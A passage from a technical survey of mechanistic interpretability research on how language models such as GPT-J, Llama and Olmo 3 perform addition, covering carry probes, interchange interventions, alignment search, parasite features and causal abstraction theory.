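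In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14–18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19–27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not determine how the middle layers build the new helix, the step that would distinguish the Clock from an alternative such as the Pizza method. They suspect these layers use the trigonometric identities for adding angles. They also found the sum's helix had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and they suggest the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses.

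### Separate circuits for separate digits

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) describe a mechanism that looks more like column addition. They looked for neurons that respond to one pair of digits at a time, such as the 7 and 1 in the units of 347 + 231. In Llama 3 8B they found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, even though the model reads 347 as a single token.

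They then copied one group's activations from one problem into another. For example, 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773, so copying the units group from the second problem into the first should change only the last digit and give 573. Such changes succeeded in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were only 24%, 15% and 33.5%. When a change failed, the other digits usually stayed correct, so the groups seem to be separate. They are also very large, since on average 60.3% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of them, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

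None of these problems required a carry. Baeumel and colleagues then copied the units group from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578. Since 7 + 5 is 12, carrying the 1 to the tens would give 582. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the last digit changed but the tens digit mostly did not. They got a similar result for carries from the tens to the hundreds, and concluded that separate mechanisms probably handle carries.

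This result does not rule out a carry in the model. Baeumel and colleagues chose the neurons using only problems without carries, so a neuron that responds to units totals of 10 or more would have stayed inactive and was probably left out of the units group. Copying the group without that neuron would leave the carry at 0 even in a model that did column addition perfectly.

They also tested Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time. Just before it wrote the hundreds digit, they found a large group of neurons for the hundreds and a smaller, short-lived one for the tens, but none for the units. They link this to earlier evidence that models compute one digit beyond the one they are about to write. A model that computed no further ahead would have the same trouble with 445 + 555 as Quirke and Barez's one-layer network.

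### The dispute over heuristics and algorithms

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that these models use neither a robust algorithm nor pure memorisation. Kantamneni and Tegmark say the models have learned an algorithm, though not the one people use. Baeumel and colleagues suggest the heuristics may be fragments of the digit circuits. Among the neurons they examined, one that detects even answers belonged to the units group, and one that detects answers from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group.

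Part of this disagreement is about the level of description. A neuron that responds to answers with a remainder of 3 after division by 5 counts as a heuristic, but it could equally be one part of a circle that repeats every five numbers. In the small modular-addition networks, each frequency alone also leaves many possible answers, but researchers call the whole method an algorithm because one short formula covers every frequency and every input.

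Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether a short formula can also predict what the neurons in a language model do. They fitted one to the 4,587 most important neurons in GPT-J. Replacing the neurons' real inputs with the formula's predictions preserved about 75% of the performance. The loss could come from imprecise fitting or from rules that the formula leaves out. Nikankin and colleagues argue for the second explanation, saying that circular features are only one of the many kinds that models use in arithmetic.

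Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, provide the best evidence for a general method of addition. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than adding on a twelve-month circle. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from the month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. The model often computed the right sum even when it named the wrong month.

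Feucht and colleagues traced much of this addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. The neurons fall into groups whose activations repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and the model uses them for months, weekdays and hours as well as for plain numbers. Removing all 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other MLP neurons in the layer instead reduced it only to 86%.

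Copying activations from a month question sometimes produced the answer 114 instead of 14. All the periods divide evenly into 100, so 14 and 114 occupy the same place on every circle, and the model needs other information to tell them apart.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found similar reuse in three Llama 3 models, where many of the same heuristic neurons were used for equations, word problems and Python code. They took problems that Llama-3-8B got right in one format but wrong in another, and copied the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the model fails when the shared circuit is in the wrong state. But the copied activations came from a run that had already computed the answer,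 so they may have contained the answer itself.

This reuse suggests that the mechanism is more than a set of tricks for one kind of prompt. It is still inexact, since Llama3-8B got about 3% of additions wrong in the tests by Nikankin and colleagues. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that language models generally combine parallel mechanisms, some more reliable than others. On their view, trust in an answer should depend on whether sound mechanisms controlled it, which can vary from one problem to the next.

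### Comparing candidate explanations

A study of a related task tested several explanations against each other. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* asked seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The exact answer depends on the sign of

$$\underbrace{\log r_1 - \log r_2}_{\text{numbers}} + \underbrace{\log s_1 - \log s_2}_{\text{units}},$$

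where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numbers and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of their units. Using logarithms to base 10, the numbers contribute 1.96 in favour of 110 cm and the units contribute 2 in favour of 1.2 m, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

The models were usually right when the quantities were far apart and much less accurate when they were close. For Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, the exact difference between the quantities explained 69% of the variation in how strongly the model preferred one answer, but only 2% among near ties. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82% overall and 76% among near ties. The exact difference hardly varies among near ties, so it could not have explained much there, but the success of the crude cues is good evidence that the models rely on them.

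The researchers also changed the models' activations. Changing the differences in numbers and units had more predictable effects than changing each quantity's size on a common scale. This is evidence against the idea that the models first convert both lengths to the same unit. It is weaker evidence that the models use heuristics, because a model could also use the two differences by adding them exactly, which would always give the correct answer. The researchers say their methods neither identify a unique mechanism nor rule out every alternative.

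### Which models and numbers the findings cover

The addition studies all use small numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark stopped at 99, Nikankin and colleagues at 300, and Baeumel and colleagues at three-digit answers. Most of the models could write the whole answer as one token. A Llama 3 model needs several tokens to write a ten-digit answer, starting with the leading digits, so it cannot use the same one-step process for the whole sum. These findings therefore do not explain the mistakes models make on sums with 20 or more digits.

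The 2026 work extends the findings to more tasks, but barely to newer models. Feucht et al. and Naganna et al. both studied Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion weights. The quantity study used newer models with up to 32 billion weights but did not test addition. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only commercial model described here, and more capable models have long since replaced it.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports finding no earlier work showing that a model that writes out its reasoning uses a conventional algorithm. It also questions whether the known addition circuits are unique or faithful, since carrying is essential to the standard procedure. Earlier researchers had used probes to detect carries in a model's activations, but they had not shown that the model used the carries.

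## Swapping the carry: tests that intervene inside the model

A probe can read a carry from a language model's activations, but only changing the carry tests whether the model uses it.

### What probes can read

A linear probe for a carry multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and predicts a carry if the total is above zero. Researchers fit the weights on problems where they know the carry, without changing the model.

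In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to detect carries in three-digit sums. Half of the problems had a carry in the column being tested, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probes' accuracy started to rise around layer 14 of 32 and was close to 100% in every column by layer 19.

This doesn't show that the model gets its answer from the carries, because other probes could read the sum itself at about the same layers. A model that found the sum another way would still contain enough information to work out the carries. For example, in 27 + 64 = 91, the tens digit is one more than 2 + 6, so the units must have carried.

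What a probe finds also depends on its shape. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained several kinds of probe to read the first digit of the answer that Gemma 2 2B was about to give to a three-digit sum. A probe that expected the digits to lie along a straight line did poorly. One that expected them to lie on a circle was right about 92% of the time in the last few layers. Its prediction is

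$$\hat y = \frac{10}{2\pi}\,\theta, \qquad \theta = \operatorname{atan2}(w_1\cdot x,\; w_2\cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the list of activations and the learned weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ project it onto a plane. The angle $\theta$ then gives the digit, like the hand of a clock with ten hours.

The researchers had chosen the sums so that the model got the first digit wrong in half of them, but a second set of probes could still predict the correct digit more than 90% of the time. Either the model contained the right answer and failed to write it, or the probes had learned to add. To find out which, Sun and his co-authors trained probes at layer 5, where the digits of both numbers could be read with 88–100% accuracy. Probes at that depth could not predict the sum, which suggests that access to the digits was not enough for a probe to do the addition. The researchers tentatively conclude that later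 layers hold partial and noisy information about the correct answer, which the probes refine.

Comparing the two predictions gives an error detector that is right more than 90% of the time. Although it was trained only on plain sums, it was also about 85% accurate on word problems in which the model wrote each step as an equation. Among 685 such steps, one detector flagged 178 wrong ones and 22 right ones. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps corrected at most 11.8% of the wrong ones, and most wordings of the request left all 22 right ones unchanged. A detector like this can be useful even if no one knows how the model adds.

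For the same reason, it is weak evidence about the mechanism. An engineer could give a model a neuron that records the carry perfectly but has no outgoing connections. A probe would read the carry from this neuron with no errors, but deleting the neuron would not affect the model's output. Trained networks can contain less extreme versions of this neuron, because the carry follows from the digits, which the network needs whatever method it uses.

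### Swapping one value between two problems

An interchange intervention replaces part of a network's activations on one problem, the base, with the corresponding part from another problem, the source. Suppose the base is 27 + 64, which carries a 1 into the tens, and the source is 18 + 11, which carries nothing. If the network does column addition, swapping only the carry should change its answer from 91 to 81.

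Other swaps give different answers. Copying all the activations that determine the answer gives 29, the answer to the source problem. In a model that combines a size estimate with a last digit, copying the size estimate gives 31, the number near 29 that ends in 1. If the source is 38 + 25, which also carries a 1, swapping the carry should leave the answer at 91.

Researchers summarise many such tests as the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree:

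$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbf{1}\big[N_{s\to b} = A_{s\to b}\big].$$

Here $P$ is the set of problem pairs, $N_{s\to b}$ is the network's answer to base $b$ after a swap from source $s$, and $A_{s\to b}$ is the algorithm's answer after the same swap. If the two answers agree for every pair, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for the swapped variable.

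A swap that has no effect on the network can still score about 50% on this measure. The units digits produce a carry in 45% of random sums, so two random sums have the same carry 50.5% of the time. For those pairs, column addition predicts that the swap will not change the output, so a swap with no effect counts as correct.

### How researchers search for the carry

Researchers have to find the carry before they can swap it, and it may not be in a single neuron. For example, the total of two neurons' values might represent the carry, while the difference between them represents something else. Suppose the values are 3 and 1 on the base problem, and 0 and 2 on the source problem. Copying either neuron's value alone from the source would change both the total and the difference. To swap only the carry, researchers would set the neurons to 2 and 0, which matches the source's total of 2 and keeps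 the base's difference of 2.

Distributed alignment search looks for such combinations automatically. It learns a rotation $R$, a matrix that redraws the axes of the activation space without stretching it, so that the carry lies along the first $k$ axes. Swapping those coordinates changes the base activations $h_b$ to

$$h' = h_b + R_k^{\top}R_k\,(h_s - h_b),$$

where $h_s$ is the source activations and $R_k$ is the first $k$ rows of $R$.

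The researchers generate many pairs of problems and use the algorithm to work out how each swap should change the answer. They choose a layer and a position in the text, and start with a random rotation. For each pair, they rotate both sets of activations, copy the first $k$ coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back and let the model finish. They adjust the rotation, but not the model's weights, to make the model more likely to produce the algorithm's answer. After many rounds, they measure the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs. A later version, Boundless distributed alignment search, also learns $k$. It starts with a gradual boundary between the swapped and unswapped coordinates and sharpens it during training.

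The search trains on the same outcome that counts as success. A rotation of 4,096 activations has 16.8 million entries, and with so many to adjust, the search might learn to produce the right answers without finding anything the model uses.

### Comparing prices in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues introduced the Boundless version and tried it on Alpaca, an early chat-style model with 7 billion weights. They told Alpaca to say "yes" only if a price was between two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and it was right 85% of the time.

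They wrote down four algorithms that would all do this task perfectly, so tests on answers could not have told them apart. One represents whether the price is above the lower limit, and another also represents whether it is below the upper limit. A third finds the midpoint of the range and measures how far the price is from it. The last treats the whole range as a single variable. The best scores for the two that check limits were 0.90 and 0.86, against about 0.50 for a random rotation. The other two reached only 0.70 and 0.72, against about 0.60 for a random rotation.

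Wu and colleagues also checked that their search had not created the result. A rotation trained on $5.49–$8.49 worked equally well on $2.51–$5.51, with a score of 0.95. Rotations also kept working when they added irrelevant text or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

More worryingly, the search scored up to 0.69 on a network with random, untrained weights, where always giving the most common answer would score 0.66. It also found directions that made this network favour the words "dog" and "give". But the score fell to zero in every transfer test. Without those tests, a researcher might have mistaken the 0.69 for weak evidence of the algorithm.

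### The benchmark's carry task

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a shared benchmark for methods that locate circuits and variables in language models. One of its tasks is adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits. Llama-3.1-8B got 96% of the additions right, while the next best of the four models tested, Gemma-2 2B, got 65%. Across the benchmark's tasks, distributed alignment search was the best method for locating variables. Sparse autoencoders, a popular technique that breaks activations into many features, did no better than individual neurons.

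The benchmark's proposed algorithm for addition has a units sum, a tens sum and a carry. Rotations could not locate this carry in Llama-3.1-8B, even though the model adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly.

The model may have no carry, or may store it in a form that a rotation cannot isolate. The second possibility is a reason to try a more flexible alignment map, the function that locates an algorithm's variables in a network's activations. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods were substantially better at locating variables in a competition based on the benchmark. But a more flexible map can also more easily produce a false match by computing the carry itself, which is hard to distinguish from finding it in the model. With no restriction on the map, any algorithm can match any network.

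### A carry that Llama does not seem to need

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a map with only a little more freedom than a rotation. It rotates the activations, then stretches or skews just two of the rotated coordinates. They trained it on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last position before the answer, using 34,400 pairs of two-digit sums. Swapping one coordinate then changed the answer as column addition predicts, turning 91 into 81 in cases like the one above. The swap worked best at layer 20, and by the usual standard they had found the carry.

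They then deleted both coordinates from the model's activations at that layer. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions instead gave an average of 99.12%. If the model had depended on this carry, accuracy should have fallen much further, because a model with no information about whether to carry would get roughly half of all sums wrong.

The small drop is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't normally use the deleted carry. Language models can compensate for ablations, and later layers may recompute the missing value or use a second copy of it.

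Another test avoids this problem. Sutter and colleagues kept the same carry but trained the map to change the answer by some other amount, from 1 to 9, instead of 10. With an amount of 3, swapping the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 88. No sensible method of addition works like this, but the search succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every amount. Its success with 10 is therefore poor evidence that the model carries, since the same kind of map can make the carry appear to control any of these changes.

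### Reading from one direction and writing to another

The false carry combines two directions in the activation space. A discriminative direction separates activations for sums with a carry from those for sums without one. A steering direction changes the answer. Pushing the activations far enough along it raises the answer by 10, and pushing them the other way lowers it by 10. The model may contain both directions without ever using the first to set the second.

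A linear map can join them. When it swaps one coordinate, the activations become

$$h' = h_b + \big(r\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,w.$$

The swap reads a value from each of the two problems along $r$ and writes the difference along $w$. With a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same direction. With a more general linear map they can differ, so the swap can read the carry from the discriminative direction and write it mostly to the steering direction, through a connection that is in the map and not in the model.

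Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature and illustrate it with a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. Adding a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but has no outgoing connections, doesn't change the model's behavior. But a swap along a direction halfway between this neuron and the one that controls the verb can make "the man" take "is" and "the woman" take "are", as though the model chose its verbs by gender. They found a similar false rule in a real model, Pythia-1b, without adding any neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, they made the topic of a review, food or entertainment, appear to control whether the model judged the review positive.

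They also proved when such a map must exist. Let $\delta_d$ be the minimum distance of the activations from the midpoint along the discriminative direction, and let $\delta_s$ be how far from the midpoint they have to move along the steering direction to change the output. Let $\varepsilon_{\max}$ be the furthest that any normal activation lies along the steering direction, and $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ the smallest distance between a normal activation and the steering threshold. Finally, $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference, along the discriminative direction, between two problems with the same carry. If the two directions are not parallel, a suitable linear map exists whenever

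$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}} > \frac{\varepsilon_{\max}+\delta_s}{2\,\delta_d}.$$

The condition ensures that swapping in a different carry moves the activations past the threshold and swapping in the same carry does not. Suppose that sums with a carry lie between 3 and 5 along the discriminative direction and those without lie between −5 and −3. Along the steering direction, all of them lie between −1 and 1, and the output changes at ±4. Swapping in a different carry changes the position along the discriminative direction by at least 6. If the map adds this full difference along the steering direction, even an activation that starts at −1 reaches at least 5, which is past the threshold. Two sums with the same carry differ by at most 2, so swapping between them moves no activation beyond 3. Every swap therefore gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

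A rotation cannot amplify what it reads, and if the two directions are perpendicular, it can write at most half of the difference to the steering direction. The difference in this example is 6, so the rotation can write at most 3 and could fail. That may be why rotations did not find the carry in Llama-3.1-8B. But the researchers proved a similar theorem for rotations when the two groups are further apart, so restricting the search to rotations reduces the risk without removing it.

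### Telling a parasite from a real feature

Sutter and colleagues' map singles out two coordinates, so they could plot its results in two dimensions. They moved activations to points all over this space and recorded how the answer changed at each point. Sums with and without a carry formed separate groups along one diagonal. The regions where the answer rose or fell by 10 lay along the other diagonal, at right angles to the first. The normal activations were all in the middle, where the answer did not change.

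A feature that the model really uses should look different. When the researchers repeated the procedure for singular and plural subjects, each group of sentences was already in the region that produces the matching verb form. Moving a sentence from its own group's usual place to the other group's was enough to change the verb.

This picture is a useful warning sign, but right angles are not part of the definition. A feature is parasitic when the two directions have no causal connection in the model's normal computation, which the researchers acknowledge is hard to define precisely. They say it should usually be enough that the directions concern unrelated properties, or that moving along one does not affect the output boundary set by the other. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated, but a carry and a change of 10 are related, so the case against the carry rests on the picture, the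 ablation and the successful swaps with other amounts.

Researchers had already disagreed about a similar problem. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described swaps that work by activating a normally dormant direction, and called them "interpretability illusions". Others replied that a swap is not necessarily misleading just because it relies on directions the model doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues accept this but argue that joining two unrelated directions is misleading whether or not either is dormant. I find this persuasive for the carry, because a swap that would work equally well for a change of 3 doesn't show how the model adds.

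None of this proves that Llama-3.1-8B has no carry. It might store one non-linearly, where this map would miss it.

### Searching for the carry in Olmo 3

The work on Llama looked at answers written in one step. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Niall Dalton looked for carries in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model that writes out its working. Its developers have published copies from three stages of post-training, the training that follows pretraining. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from preferences between answers, and finally practised on problems with checkable answers. Dalton used sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. Almost none of the four-digit sums and none of the six-digit ones appeared in the public post-training data.

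Probes could read the carries, but much less reliably than in Yan's study. At the end of the question, they identified the carry coming into a column 71% of the time in the first-stage model and 74% in the final one, averaged over all layers. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 57%. Two-thirds of the way through the written working, the probes scored 57% and 61%, hardly better than that baseline. They had at most 192 training problems, which may explain part of the difference from Yan's results.

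Dalton then tried to change the carry in three ways. The simplest was steering, which moves the activations along the probe's own direction $u$ until they look like those of a problem with the opposite carry:

$$h' = h + (\mu_{1-c} - h\cdot u)\,u,$$

where $c$ is the true carry and $\mu_{1-c}$ is the average position along $u$ of problems with the opposite one. Compared with pushes of the same size in random directions, this changed the odds of the predicted answer by less than half a percent. The direction that best revealed the carry did not control it.

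The next test used Boundless distributed alignment search on pairs of four-digit sums in which a different carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. For example, removing the carry into the tens in 2,347 + 1,225 = 3,572 should give 3,562. On 64 new pairs, the best rotations, which were at layer 7, produced the complete predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in the first-stage model and eight pairs (12.5%) in the final model. The searches selected about half of the 4,096 dimensions to swap, whereas each variable in Alpaca had needed only 5–10% of the space. In the first-stage model, the swap also left the other digits intact only 62.5% of the time.

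The last method, activation patching, copies activations directly without learning a rotation. Dalton tried different layers and lengths of text on 16 problems, then tested the best combination on 64 others. That combination replaced the activations for the eight tokens just before the column in question, at layer 27 of 32. The model never gave the complete predicted answer, and it preferred the predicted digit in only 42% of cases.

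The one faint positive sign came from 15 pairs taken from the models' own working, where patching raised the odds of the predicted digit by roughly a quarter to a half. The effect on the complete answer was smaller. Dalton treats the result as exploratory because the main test had failed.

### Exchanging and hiding the written working

Changing the written working had much larger effects. In one experiment, Dalton had each model finish sums from working that either it or the other model had written, cut off just before the final answer. On 100 two- and four-digit sums, the first-stage model got 89% right with its own working and 96% with the final model's. The final model got 91% right with the first-stage model's working and 95% with its own. Later training had improved the model's written working, but there was no clear sign that it had changed how the model used working it was given.

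Neither model needed written working for these sums, since they got 99% and 98% right without it. Both were then tested on ten problems that they could solve unaided but where the first-stage model's working had led to a wrong answer. Given that working again, the first-stage model repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems, while the final model gave it on seven and recovered on three. The sample is small, but it shows that a model can depend on written working it doesn't need.

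When the models had to answer two-thirds of the way through the working, they were right only 17–22% of the time, although they had been right almost every time before reading any of it. Half-finished working probably draws a model towards the partial results it contains. In a related test on four- and six-digit sums, the models usually did not settle on the right answer until near the end. These results differ from the early commitment that Boppana and colleagues and Scalena and colleagues found, and they are a reason not to assume that a model has already decided on an answer when a probe can read it early.

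In the remaining experiments, Dalton hid parts of the working by preventing the model from attending to them. Hiding the step that used a carry did little more damage than hiding a random step, because the previous step had often already stated the carry and the model could still find it there. Hiding both steps did much more damage. The final model's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%, compared with 78.6% when a random pair of steps was hidden. The first-stage model's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 57.1%, compared with 89.3% for a random pair.

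This is the study's best evidence that written carries affect the answer. But hiding them also changed digits in other columns and sometimes stopped the model from finishing, so not all of the damage comes from losing one carry. In subtraction, the written borrowing steps did not stand out in the same way.

### What the failed swaps leave open

Olmo 3 may still have a carry inside even though the swaps failed. Dalton lists several possible explanations: the carry might be spread over many positions or layers, or stored non-linearly, or the search might have covered the wrong place or stopped at a poor solution. The model might also add without using a separate carry.

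The design of the alignment search suggests another explanation. The model was continuing a written calculation that had already stated the carry, and the swap changed the activations at only one place, so attention in later layers could read the carry from the text again. Patching at layer 27 has a similar weakness because it leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so later tokens can still get the original carry from them. A model that relied completely on its written carries might therefore fail both tests.

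If so, the failed swaps and the successful suppression experiments are consistent. The model would read the carry from the text when needed instead of keeping it in one place in its activations. Hiding the written carry while swapping the internal one could test this. If the swap then worked, the text had been overriding the swap.

The results also provide little evidence about models that answer without showing their working. According to Dalton, nobody has yet found a way to change a digit inside an ordinary pretrained language model so that the resulting carry updates and the rest of the calculation stays intact.

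### Controls for a swap test

A convincing test has to include both pairs with different carries and pairs with the same carry, and report their results separately. Averaging the results can hide a swap that does nothing, and testing only pairs with different carries can miss a swap that changes the answer every time. The source problems should also make rival explanations predict different answers, such as 81, 31 and 29 for 27 + 64.

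The same search should fail on an untrained network or when given a false algorithm, such as one in which a carry adds 3. If it succeeds in either case, its success with column addition is little evidence that the student adds that way. An alignment should also keep working on new numbers and wordings without further training, as one did in Alpaca.

Deleting the dimensions thought to hold the carry should cause errors in sums that need it, much more often than deleting the same number of random dimensions. If accuracy hardly changes, the researchers have to look for a backup copy of the carry before they conclude that the model does not use it.

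Even all of this cannot distinguish a carry from a direct adjustment to the answer, because removing a carry into the tens always lowers the sum by 10. The two differ in their effect on the next carry. In 157 + 248 = 405, the units carry a 1 into the tens, and 5 + 4 + 1 then carries a 1 into the hundreds. Removing the first carry should also remove the second, giving 395. Subtracting 10 from the finished answer also gives 395, but leaves the second carry at 1. Researchers can tell the two apart by locating both carries independently, swapping the first and checking whether the second changes.

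A failed search also needs a control network that is known to carry and on which the same method succeeds. Mueller and colleagues did something similar when they trained a model to contain a known circuit for a language task. Researchers could do the same for addition by using interchange interventions during training to build in a carry. If they then found the carry in that network but not in Olmo 3, the failure would be much stronger evidence that Olmo 3 works differently.

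## Whether the evidence can single out one algorithm

A swap test compares a network with one algorithm at a time, and a network that passes the test for one algorithm might also pass it for another. An explanation is identifiable if no other explanation fits the evidence.

When adding 157 and 248, there are two ways to find the carry into the hundreds. Column addition uses the carry into the tens, while a lookahead method, like the one in the accurate small networks described earlier, works directly from the digits. Both methods produce the same carries and the same answer, 405. But if someone changes the carry into the tens from 1 to 0 and leaves the digits alone, column addition gives 395, while the lookahead method gives 495.

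Researchers can therefore distinguish these algorithms by intervening on the network, but only if they know which part of it represents the carry, and most of the difficulty is in identifying that part.

### Stones that add

Philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised a version of this problem. They argued that almost any physical system implements any computation, if implementing a computation only requires that the system's states can be paired with the computation's states. Suppose a stone warms in the sun from 12:00 to 12:03, and we label its state at 12:00 "add 7 and 4", at 12:01 "write 1, carry 1", at 12:02 "add 2, 6 and 1", and at 12:03 "answer 91". By that definition, the stone has gone through the steps of 27 + 64 in the right order.

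David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the pairing must also hold in cases that did not occur. If the sum had been 21 + 64, column addition would not have carried, but the stone would have warmed in the same way. He also required the system to have a separate part for each part of the computation's state, such as the carry and the digit, and these parts must affect each other in the same pattern as in the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) take up this reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* and try to specify the matching pattern exactly.

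### A definition based on interventions

They use causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out in full. The theory treats both the network and the algorithm as lists of variables, each with a rule that computes it from other variables. An intervention overrides some of these rules, for example by holding a variable at a chosen value.

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network and $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm. A function $\tau$ translates complete states of the network into complete states of the algorithm, and $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The two models match if

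$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers, where Run gives the value of every variable after the intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm.

In the most common version, called constructive abstraction, each variable in the algorithm has its own group of neurons. The groups cannot overlap, and the translation ignores any neurons left over.

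A simplified version of an example in *Causal Abstraction* has two intermediate variables. The input is two pairs of digits, $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$, each 0 or 1, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm computes $Y_1$, whether $a=b$, and $Y_2$, whether $c=d$, and says yes if $Y_1=Y_2$. The network has four neurons,

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c),$$

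and its later layers compute the score

$$\big|(h_1+h_2)-(h_3+h_4)\big| - 0.99\,(h_1+h_2+h_3+h_4).$$

It outputs yes if the score is 0 or less. $h_1+h_2$ is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 otherwise, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ form the group for $Y_1$. The other two form the group for $Y_2$.

On the input 0, 0, 0, 1, only the first pair matches. The score is 0.01 and the answer is no. Copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ from an input that starts with 1, 0 changes the score to −1.98 and the answer to yes. The algorithm also switches to yes when $Y_1$ changes from "same" to "different". There are only 16 inputs, so someone could check all 256 swaps for each variable and all 4,096 for both together, and the model's answer would match the algorithm's every time.

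The full definition requires the intermediate values to match as well as the final answers. It is stricter than interchange intervention accuracy, which compares only the final answers, usually on a sample of swaps.

In trained networks, separate groups of neurons seldom match an algorithm's variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that earlier work on a network trained to compare pairs found no groups of neurons that matched $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ until the activations were rotated. Their definition of implementation therefore allows a reversible alignment map, such as a rotation, before the grouping, so whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps are permitted.

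They give an example of how much can depend on that class. A circuit computes $D_1$, whether the first pair matches, and separately computes $D_2$, the final answer, from all four inputs. It outputs $D_2$, so $D_1$ has no effect on the answer. But if a map defines $Y_2$ as whether $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree, the circuit counts as implementing the algorithm with two comparisons. This requires a strange intervention. To set $Y_1$ to "different", a researcher has to change $D_1$ and also replace the rule for $D_2$ with one that outputs yes exactly when the second pair differs. This replacement adds a dependence on $Y_1$ that the circuit itself lacks.

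### Counting every explanation

Even without exotic maps, the usual criteria can accept many explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts them in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of logic gates compute XOR, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

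One common strategy, which Méloux and colleagues call "where then what", is to find a circuit that does the task and then interpret its parts. Nikankin and colleagues used it to study arithmetic in Llama. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in their network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each neuron in these circuits, they then listed the logic gates that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

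The opposite strategy, "what then where", starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network, as in the search for the carry in Olmo 3. The researchers listed 56 formulas for computing XOR in a network of this depth. They tested only two algorithms in this example, but both could be matched to groups of neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 ways in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% had exactly one under the second. The first strategy's counts are too low because its search skipped the larger circuits.

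These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for arithmetic. XOR has only four inputs, apart from a little added noise, so a proposed gate has few cases to get right. An algorithm found in two places also counts as two explanations, though the network may simply contain a spare copy. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that more demanding tasks allow fewer explanations.

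The problem also occurs in networks with more than six hidden neurons. The researchers trained a network with layers of 128 neurons to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can search a language model exhaustively, so the number of valid explanations there is unknown.

### With no limit on the map, every algorithm fits

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, under mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that does the task if the alignment map can be any reversible function. This holds for all interventions that copy in values from other inputs, including several at once.

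The theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can;
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer;
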